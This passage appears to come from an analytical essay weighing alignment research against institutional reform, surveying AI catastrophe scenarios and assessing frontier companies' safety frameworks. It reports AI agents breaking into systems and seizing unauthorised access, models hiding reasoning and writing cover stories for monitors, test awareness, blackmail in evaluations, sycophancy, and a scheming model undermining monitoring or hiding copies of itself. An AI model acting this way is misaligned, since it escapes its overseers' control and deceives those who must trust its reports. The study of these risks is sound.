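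People also disagree about the starting numbers. If Casper is right about existing methods, the technical factor might be 0.9, and improving organisations would be worth four and a half times as much as improving methods. Someone as pessimistic as Byrnes might put it at 0.1. The technical factor would then be the weaker one, and improving methods would be worth twice as much as improving organisations. So two people can agree about how badly companies behave and still disagree about where the next researcher should work.

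The model leaves out the option of never building such systems, which needs no alignment method. If institutions created a 5% chance that the world would never build them, and the other 95% of cases matched the first row, the chance of safety would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145, almost as high as with the better organisations in the third row. This strengthens the case for institutions, although Byrnes doubts that any ban could last forever. The model also leaves out the systemic effects in Casper's second step, which could cause a catastrophe even if everyone followed a good method.

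### Whether smarter AI would fix the institutions

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to Casper's idea that safety is an endless struggle. Habryka argued that if people learn to control or align AI far more capable than themselves, the problems of coordination and institution-building will change completely, because smarter people could solve most of them. If people fail, they will no longer be able to run institutions at all. Either way, the critical period would last a few decades at most and end with humanity handing control to a more intelligent successor. Whether that successor shares people's preferences is partly a social matter, but much of it is technical.

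Casper replied that this view seemed to assume that ordinary institutions would inevitably lose control to some small regime, or that they ought to. He thought this unlikely, and warned that people can easily use such a belief to justify harmful actions. Habryka denied having any small regime in mind, and argued that governments have already had to change how they work because of the internet and the spread of democracy, and that much smarter systems would force further changes. Habryka thought it mattered whether institutions make good decisions, not whether the present ones survive. Casper apologised for suggesting that Habryka wanted people to lose control, and the exchange ended without settling to what extent smarter AI would help.

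Casper answers more fully in the interview with Shapira. He accepts that some years will be more dangerous than others, but doesn't expect getting through one particular decade to make people safe afterwards. The world survived the nuclear dangers of the 1960s and is still vulnerable to nuclear war. He also expects years to pass between AI becoming able to automate a great deal of work and actually doing so, because organisations are slow to change.

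Habryka is probably right that intelligence would help with some coordination problems. Countries often refuse to sign a treaty because they can't check whether the others are keeping it, and better AI might make checking easy. But two companies in a race can both understand that they would be safer if they slowed down, and still not trust each other enough to do it. Better advice from AI wouldn't necessarily change what each stands to gain by going first. OpenAI had some of the most capable models in the world in July 2026, yet its teams hadn't told one another about the agents' message board. Habryka was talking about far more capable systems, so this is only weak evidence against the argument.

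Even if Habryka is right, today's institutions matter a great deal, because they will determine how carefully companies build the first of these systems and whether anyone gets a second attempt if it goes badly. Shapira thought his main disagreement with Casper was over whether there would be a second attempt. Shapira, who puts the chance of doom at around 50%, expects that people will not recover from the first serious failure with superintelligent AI. Casper thinks recovery is more likely. If people can recover from early failures, they can develop some of the missing methods afterwards, as engineers did with aircraft. If they can't, the methods have to exist beforehand, which makes alignment research much more urgent.

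### How good alignment methods are in 2026

Casper's evidence that existing methods are good enough comes mostly from three incidents in 2025 and early 2026. A version of ChatGPT flattered its users so much that it sometimes encouraged suicide. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler. Grok also let people make nude pictures of others without their consent. According to Casper, researchers had understood the faults behind all three by the end of 2023, and the companies could have avoided them. He guesses that for every catastrophe caused by a responsible developer following best practice, 10 or 100 will be caused by people who ignore best practice or want to do harm.

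He noted that none of the three involved an agent carrying out a complex task. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test.

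Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both the organisation and the models. In the first three, someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment, which let the models reach the internet. In the fourth, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic describes a failure of operational security and two faults in alignment: the models reasoned their way to conclusions that suited them, and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Casper could fairly reply that more careful testing would have prevented most of this. But the models' faults were real, and Anthropic had described both in earlier reports without managing to remove them.

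Training often works well on specific faults that researchers can measure. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Claude models in invented situations that tempted them to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. One model did so 22% of the time. Training it on thousands of similar situations in which an AI resisted the temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

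The most efficient training data, which looked quite different from the test, consisted of conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations worked as well as the best training on test-like situations, and used about a twenty-eighth as much data. The model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass one test.

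Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on the test can hide a problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. Another reason to distrust its good results is that, as the researcher Neel Nanda recounted in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations but had also become much better at noticing when it was being tested.

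Jan Leike, who left OpenAI and now works on alignment at Anthropic, is less worried about this. His essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed some training data that had made the next model, Opus 4.5, suspicious of tests. The finished model was less suspicious and better behaved, so Leike thinks most of the improvement was real. He also found that simple changes to training were very effective, which lends some support to Casper's claim.

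AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems search for ways to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The systems reduced all ten, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But this depended on existing public tests for the faults. Anthropic's own summary, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

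Misbehaviour by AI agents may be getting harder to detect. One of the best ways to catch it is to read an agent's written reasoning, as OpenAI now does. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on tools that inspect what happens inside a model. A company that relied only on the methods of early 2026 would probably see less of what its newer models were doing.

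All this evidence concerns systems that people can still mostly understand. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", and says nobody has worked out how to check a model whose actions humans can't understand. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, makes the same distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current models pretty well aligned, but thinks this is because their faults have been easy to detect. He worries most about training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, for example by running a business. Such training could reward a model for gathering money and influence, and a model with goals of its own would have a reason to behave well until its developers stopped checking.

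The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't quite fit that description, because they were trying to do well in a test and discussed their plans openly. The incident is evidence that companies can't yet reliably align the agents they are building, but not that the hardest version of the problem has arrived. Casper's claim that existing methods are good enough is reasonable for ordinary chatbots and doubtful for today's most capable agents. It has hardly any support for systems much smarter than people, whose alignment he would stop researchers from studying.

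Casper's warning that alignment serves whoever controls the training is better supported. Leike says it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents, each about a different statement of how the model should behave, and then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. A company that masters this technique still has to decide who writes the statement.

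## How company decisions could lead to catastrophe

Researchers who worry mainly about catastrophe can reply that they do not neglect organisations, because almost every catastrophe they describe starts with somebody's bad decision. A company has to train the dangerous model, connect it to something important, and miss or ignore the signs of trouble. On this view, working out how AI could cause a catastrophe already involves thinking about organisations.

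*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) offers some support for this reply. All three authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, and they published it within weeks of the center's Statement on AI Risk, which critics attacked for not mentioning any company. The overview sorts catastrophic risks by source.

| Source of risk | Kind of cause | What could go wrong | Some proposed remedies |
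|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus | Restrict access to the most dangerous models and make developers liable for damage |
| AI race | Structural | Companies and armies rush out unsafe systems or hand control to them | Safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | A developer leaks a dangerous model or suppresses its staff's concerns | Audits, better security and several layers of defence |
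| Rogue AIs | Internal to the AI | A system pursues a flawed goal or deceives its developers | Research on how to control AI |

Organisations appear in more than one row, since companies and armies also compete in the AI race. Hendrycks and colleagues describe only rogue AIs as a more technical problem than the rest.

### Accidents and layers of defence

Hendrycks and colleagues treat organisations as a separate source of risk because accidents happen even without malice or competitive pressure. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk because of poor maintenance and a procedural failure, killing at least 66 people. At Chernobyl in 1986, a badly prepared night shift mishandled a safety test. They also cite the *Challenger* disaster, which is a weaker example because NASA was still under pressure from its own launch schedule, even though the space race had mostly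 ended.

Public control of AI, one of the proposed remedies, might stop companies from racing each other, but it might not prevent accidents. Both Soviet accidents happened at state-run sites that had no commercial rivals.

Their AI example is much smaller. Researchers at OpenAI were training a model to write uplifting text when someone tidying the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the training rewarded the opposite of what they wanted. Overnight, the model learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text. A similar mistake with a much more capable model could do real damage before anyone came in the next morning.

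Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that AI companies use the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering. Each safeguard is like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. An AI company's safeguards include its safety culture, information security, tools that detect unusual behaviour, and red teams, which attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses.

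A calculation with invented numbers shows both the appeal of this model and its main weakness. Suppose a company has five safeguards, each of which misses a given danger one time in five. If they fail independently, all five miss it about once in 3,100 projects (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). Now suppose that one project in 50 is so rushed that each safeguard misses the danger half the time. All five then miss it on about one rushed project in 32 (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031). Rushed projects would make up 2% of the total but account for about two-thirds of the cases in which all five safeguards fail.

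Adding layers of protection helps much less if one manager with a deadline can weaken them all. OpenAI's ExploitGym test lacked several layers, including routine monitoring and a properly sealed test environment.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tell an invented story about a chief risk officer who warns that a company's safeguards are too weak for its next model. The other executives reply that competitors do even less. The officer reluctantly signs off, loses a similar argument about a later model, resigns, and says nothing in public because of a non-disparagement agreement. A year after they published this guess about how companies behave, it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign such agreements.

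### A model that never leaves the company

A company can also cause a catastrophe with a model it never releases. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describe how internal deployment could end in a loss of control:

1. A company builds a model that can do AI research, and uses it to develop the next model.
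2. It gives the model access to code, computing power and perhaps its own monitoring system.
3. Research speeds up until staff can no longer check all the work.
4. The model is scheming, which means that it covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.
5. It uses its access to weaken the monitoring, hide copies of itself or influence its successors, and the company can't regain control.

The first step is already happening to some extent. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company gains a lot by automating their work. Keeping a model internal also prevents rivals from learning from it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), both companies now have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. A mathematician at Anthropic used one to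 prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

For the second step, Stix and colleagues distinguish between permission to read a company's systems, to write new code, and to run that code. A model with all three could change the company's software without a person's approval. Broad permissions make the model more useful, so a company in a hurry has a reason to grant them. The company may also have less reason to add safeguards than before a public release, because its reputation depends mostly on what customers see.

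Stix and colleagues illustrate the third step with a rough calculation. They assume that better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, a 3-fold improvement, and that an AI system that does research raises this to 9-fold. The company then makes a normal year's progress in six months, since 9^0.5 = 3. They call this tripling the rate, but because progress compounds, it only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold improvement each year, or a normal year's progress in four months. Either way, people outside the company would have less time to prepare, and might not know that anything had changed.

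The fourth step is the most uncertain. Stix and colleagues imagine a model with the broad goal of improving AI research. It makes training much cheaper, so the company trusts it with more responsibility. Then ethics reviews and legal checks start to slow it down. Whenever it gets round a review or check and the research goes better, training rewards the evasion, until the model habitually avoids oversight.

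OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with their surroundings. But those agents mostly discussed their plans openly, and a scheming model would hide them. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy monitors. That is closer to scheming, though the sources are anonymous, and a model that hides how it cheated on a task doesn't necessarily have a long-term plan.

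### Why withholding a model may not help

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

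If a company doesn't release a model, criminals can't use it unless someone steals it. But the company's own use of the model can still cause harm, as Stix and colleagues describe. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

A company could interrupt this route earlier, when it decides what the model may do internally. For example, staff could let the model suggest changes to the training code but not make them, and could keep the monitoring system on computers it can't reach. Stix and colleagues also want companies to test models for scheming before using them internally. These precautions will probably make a company slower than rivals that don't take them, so it may not keep them up voluntarily.

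Good decisions would also depend on technical progress in testing for scheming and in securing computer systems. A test for scheming has to work on a model that may recognise the test and behave well until it is over. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Limits on permissions can work without anyone knowing what the model is planning, but only if the model can't break into the computer systems involved. OpenAI's agents obtained administrator rights over the service they shared, which OpenAI had never given them.

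### A small group that seizes power

A company could keep full control of its models and still cause a catastrophe if a few people used them to take over a country. Ordinary coups need many conspirators, and soldiers and officials who will go along with them, any of whom can refuse or warn someone. If AI systems could do these people's work, a much smaller group might succeed.

Stix and colleagues describe how such a catastrophe might begin. An executive at an AI company and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to its newest model. At first they may only be trying to protect its secrets. With nobody checking, they start to use the model for their own purposes, such as planning a political campaign or finding an official's psychological weaknesses. A human employee might object to such work or leave a paper trail, but the model could do it quietly. By the time outsiders notice,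 the group may have better intelligence and cyberweapons than the government.

A company might also gain this kind of power without planning to. If a government came to rely on one company's AI for its most important work, the company's leaders could pressure the government just by threatening to withdraw the service.

Someone inside a company has already adjusted a model in its leader's favour, on a small scale. In early 2025, users found that the instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok included a line telling it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer seemed to confirm this. This was far from a coup, and it came out quickly because Grok was a public product. The same line in an internal model's instructions could go unnoticed for much longer. Stix and colleagues also worry that an employee could tamper with training so that a model, and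 the models it later helps to build, stay secretly loyal to that employee.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) connects this danger to research on real coups. Whether military units obey a coup's leaders depends partly on who seems to be in control and whom others are expected to support. Someone whose AI ran an army's communications could perhaps fake those signals. Rulers have long protected themselves by dividing armed force between rival bodies, and a government could similarly buy AI from several suppliers. But this works only if no single coalition can block every way of restoring civilian control. For example, a government might be able to recover through the army, the police or the courts, but if all three relied on one company's models, that company's leaders could block them all.

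This route assumes that AI can replace the cooperation of many people, that one group gets far ahead, and that nobody with a comparable system opposes that group. The second assumption looks doubtful while Anthropic and OpenAI are so close, though rapid automated research could open a gap.

The most useful decision would be to ensure that no individual or small team can use the best model alone and without a record. This can conflict with security, because restricting access makes a model harder for spies to steal but also means that fewer colleagues can see how it is used. A company that withholds its strongest model for fear of misuse or loss of control could make it easier for its own leaders to misuse it.

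Alignment could also make a coup easier, because its leaders would need a model that reliably obeys them. Casper gave this as one reason not to prioritise alignment. But technical work could also produce ways to detect secret loyalties in models, and models that refuse to help anyone seize power, including the people who trained them. Without such methods, a company could follow good access rules and still not know whose orders its model would put first. The coup's leaders would face a related risk, since a model powerful enough to take over a country for them might keep control itself.

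### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that nobody plans and that could happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Voters and customers have some control over governments and companies, but Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions serve people largely because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers, who might refuse an order. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, institutions would have much less reason to do what people want.

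The process could begin with a sensible choice, such as a company letting AI pick its suppliers and investments because the AI decides faster and better than the managers did. Competitors do the same or lose business. People stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, so fewer of them could take over those decisions again. As wages shrink, the government raises more of its money from AI companies and has less reason to listen to citizens, much as some oil states can ignore people whose taxes they don't need. Meanwhile, the companies use their profits to influence the law.

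Managers may not notice how much control they are giving up to AI systems. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. If an AI system chooses the three options that a manager sees and describes the advantages of each, it may have most of the real authority even though the manager makes the final decision. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions will remove human judgement if they treat it as an expensive bottleneck, and eventually nobody would have the expertise to challenge the AI systems.

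Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments tried to solve the problem by taxing AI and sharing out the money, citizens would come to depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on them. People would then have to trust the government to keep paying.

The argument is weaker when it moves from dependence to a permanent loss of control. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, people routinely delegate decisions and keep the power to change the rules. Patients, for example, depend on surgeons without being ruled by them. The loss would be permanent only if people also had no realistic way to regain their influence. Aligned AI systems might even help people keep that influence by warning them early and helping them organise. Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that a company under pressure from competitors can hear the warning and still hand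 the next decision to AI.

So far there is more evidence that people rely on AI than that institutions are escaping human control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found individuals who treated the AI as an authority and appeared to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word, though they could stop doing so. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, cite a study in which advertisements for freelance writing and coding work fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared. This supports the claim that AI can replace workers, but doesn't show that those workers lost political influence.

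### Sudden and cumulative catastrophes

AI could cause a catastrophe gradually, although people usually picture a single terrible event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual picture the decisive hypothesis and the gradual one the accumulative hypothesis. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over time, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Climate change is a rough parallel, because it results from many emissions that each matter little.

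Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, constant surveillance discourages protest, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to fix.

This differs from gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a collapse. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy booms and crime falls while people slowly lose their say in how things are run. In both accounts, ordinary decisions by companies and governments, including ones nobody would consider dangerous alone, can add up to a catastrophe.

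The accumulative hypothesis complicates the argument that researchers can give less attention to harms from deployers because people can correct those harms. Australia could end Robodebt partly because it had working courts. If enough AI failures weakened such institutions, a similar mistake might go uncorrected. But failures can also strengthen institutions, as crashes did in aviation. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but offers no data on whether they would offset the damage. Researchers could look for evidence by checking whether governments now correct faulty automated decisions faster or more slowly than they did ten years ago.

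A single company can do little to interrupt either process. A bank or welfare agency could keep enough staff who know how to do its work without AI, and refuse to delegate any decision it couldn't reverse. But this costs money, and a business that does it alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. The most important decision is therefore probably one made by a legislature or internationally. Even then, Kulveit and colleagues expect laws that require human oversight to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a rule the more profit it costs them.

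They also want technical advances, such as AI systems whose work people can understand, AI delegates that represent people's interests at machine speed, and measures of how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Aligning each system with its owner wouldn't be enough, because the owners' incentives cause much of the problem. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

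### What these accounts know about real companies

Critics can fairly answer that describing how organisations might contribute to a catastrophe is different from studying how real ones make decisions. Little of this research uses evidence from inside AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on disasters in other industries and on invented stories. Kulveit and colleagues argue from economics and history, and Kasirzadeh from a thought experiment. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* draws on studies of how real armies and governments behave.

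Stix and colleagues did a lot of research, mostly on regulation. They examined more than 20 laws and proposed laws on AI, and compared the rules for dangerous industries such as pesticides and experimental aircraft. They had only a handful of public facts about what AI companies do internally, such as how long OpenAI used GPT-4 before releasing it. They acknowledge that no public evidence shows what internal models have access to.

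Mills's sources inside the companies say that executives have lost touch with the dangers and may put profit first. Their accounts are useful evidence of what employees fear, but they don't establish who made a particular decision or what those people knew at the time.

The lack of evidence from inside companies affects the theories. Stix and colleagues mostly treat a company as one person who weighs the benefits of giving a model more access and then decides. But sociologists who study accidents have found that organisations can also drift into danger through small exceptions that nobody considers together. If a model gains dangerous access this way, executives may never get the chance to refuse it.

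But researchers can't wait for a catastrophe before asking how one might happen, and speculation can still help them look in the right place. In April 2025 Stix and colleagues suggested that companies might run internal models with weaker safeguards than public ones, and called this speculative. The Hugging Face break-in happened fifteen months later, during a test that combined an unreleased model with weakened safeguards. That is a good result for a report written with so little information, though Stix and colleagues couldn't have predicted why staff would let a suspicious run continue in June.

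Research on catastrophic risk does consider organisations, but critics who say it rarely studies how actual companies make decisions are mostly right. A researcher with access to a frontier developer could learn a lot from routine records, such as who approved each internal model's permissions and how often anyone has taken a permission away. For now, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, outsiders learn about internal deployment only when companies choose to tell them.

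## Who can stop a release inside the company

Several groups at a frontier developer examine a model before its release, but most of them can only give advice. Outsiders know this mainly from safety frameworks, the policies developers publish on which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. These frameworks are also the best public record of decision rights, the written rules on who may start, pause, stop or resume an activity.

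### From test results to the board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous biological capabilities, and staff test models against them. A model reaches the High threshold if it could give someone with basic technical training real help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI has similar thresholds for cyberattacks and for AI that speeds up AI research. It tracks only dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

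The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, which recommends what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. An appendix to the framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone they designate. This person makes the final decision to release, accepts any remaining risk, and appoints the advisory group's members. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

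| Who | May recommend | May block a release | May overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers and safety staff | Yes | No | Nobody |
| Safety Advisory Group | Yes | No | Nobody outside the group |
| Chief executive or delegate | Makes the decision | Yes | The advisory group |
| Board and its safety committee | Yes | Yes | The chief executive |

Formally, directors are the first people who can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, but they don't work on the model and depend on management for most of what they know about it. In July 2026, even the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the agents' message board or didn't see why it mattered, so the committee probably couldn't have acted on it.

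OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, confirmed this to the Associated Press in November 2025 but declined to say whether the committee had ever delayed one. If it never has, managers may be bringing it only models that are ready, or the committee may be too deferential. A yearly count of delayed releases would help outsiders tell which, without revealing anything about the models.

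Anthropic gives one safety official a larger role. Under its 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. If they chose to go ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust first. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

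An officer who shares the decision is better placed to stop a release than a group that only advises. But the officer in 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, who presumably also wanted the company's research to move quickly. In a bank, by contrast, the chief risk officer doesn't usually run trading as well.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

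*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework that fully met every criterion would have scored 100%. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

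They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Best existing practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

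The gap is largest for governance, which suggests companies could improve most there without new science. Any company could appoint a risk officer now, even though nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks well. The median score for having a risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies also scored 0% on internal audit. Most of them used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final say or a veto.

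These figures support the critics' claim about priority better than a list of company failures does, because they identify specific improvements that are available and probably cheap. They also give some support to the claim about attention. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the unsolved problems at each stage of managing AI risk, including cases where experts agree on what to do but companies haven't done it. It leaves out governance to keep the project manageable, though governance may be added later.

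The scores measure what companies have written, not what they do. A company may be careful but publish a vague document because its lawyers prefer it, or publish a precise document and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and had to use their own judgement in scoring. A score of 18% therefore means that an outsider can't predict from a company's framework what the company will do, but it doesn't measure how safe the company is.

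The title of a paper by Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) states its conclusion: *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They sorted the framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, allow or refuse an action. They found that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of known AI risks and allows the chief executive to deploy very dangerous systems.

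The critics are right that the chief executive holds the power. Many sentences in the framework sound absolute, such as the promise not to deploy High models without adequate safeguards, but the chief executive decides what is adequate. The same is true of almost any policy a company writes for itself, but such a policy can still change what the company does.

OpenAI's treatment of its model Astra is a good test of the strictest rule in the company's framework, which is to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have such capabilities in cybersecurity, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the threshold. The halt was only partial. By 18 August some Astra training and evaluations met the company's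 new security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same Critical rating.

The framework did have an effect, since crossing the threshold led to delays and stricter security. But OpenAI also wrote the standard that allowed work to continue, and judged whether it had met that standard. Under a rule of this kind, managers may have to stop and think, but they can still decide to resume work.

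OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. Its threshold for serious harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail. But it applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, and much of it would therefore not cover a research model like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

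### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's 2025 revision added a clause saying that the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

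There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If anyone can already download a model that helps with cyberattacks, strict limits on a similar model will frustrate honest customers and hardly slow down criminals. But Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry if several companies measure risk against their competitors. Suppose the strength of safeguards were scored out of 100, and OpenAI required 80 while a rival required 60. OpenAI could drop to 65 and still be more protective. If the rival then dropped to 40, OpenAI could drop to 45. It would have kept its promise to stay more protective than its rival both times, but its safeguards would be little more than half as strong as before.

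Anthropic made a related change in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind, partly because it thought stopping would achieve little if competitors carried on. The company says its commitment to safety hasn't changed. When OpenAI announced a pause that August, Anthropic replied that its own safeguards made one unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report. Publishing that much evidence lets outsiders check a company's reasoning, but the company still decides whether the reasoning is good enough to continue.

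Barkett and colleagues proposed testing for drift by checking whether revisions follow new evidence or competitors' moves. By that test, the result is mixed. The two clauses about competitors are what we would expect if standards were slipping. But OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to rewrite its framework followed an incident of its own, which looks more like learning. Axios reports that most of the old document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

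### A release that testers doubted

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how a release review can fail even when staff notice a problem. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in automated tests and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and it released the update on 25 April.

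Users soon found that the updated ChatGPT would praise terrible ideas and encourage people's anger and delusions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it, and admitted that the release had been the wrong call.

The testers were in a similar position to Roger Boisjoly before the *Challenger* launch. They sensed that something was wrong but had no figures to set against those of the people who wanted to go ahead. The company had never built a test that would have measured the problem. Following the Preparedness Framework perfectly wouldn't have helped either, because flattery isn't one of the three dangers it tracks.

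The right decision is easier to see in hindsight. Testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out fine, and a company that stopped for every doubt would release very little. To judge the decision fairly, one would need OpenAI's records of how often similar doubts had come up before and how often they had been right.

Its response was sensible, though. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and the other results looked good. This gives testers' doubts more weight without giving testers a veto.

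The withdrawal also depended on the kind of product. OpenAI could replace the model on its own servers within days, and millions of users quickly reported the fault. Neither safeguard exists if a company publishes a model for anyone to download, or gives a flawed model broad access to the company's internal systems.

### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board has tried only once to use its greatest power, which is to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled the company removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nobody disputed the board's right to remove him.

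Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman had agreed to return by five days after his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

The dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI wasn't clearly about safety, although people often cite it as proof that a board can't put safety ahead of business. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI found that concerns about product safety hadn't caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If she is right,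 the board lacked the information it needed to oversee releases at all.

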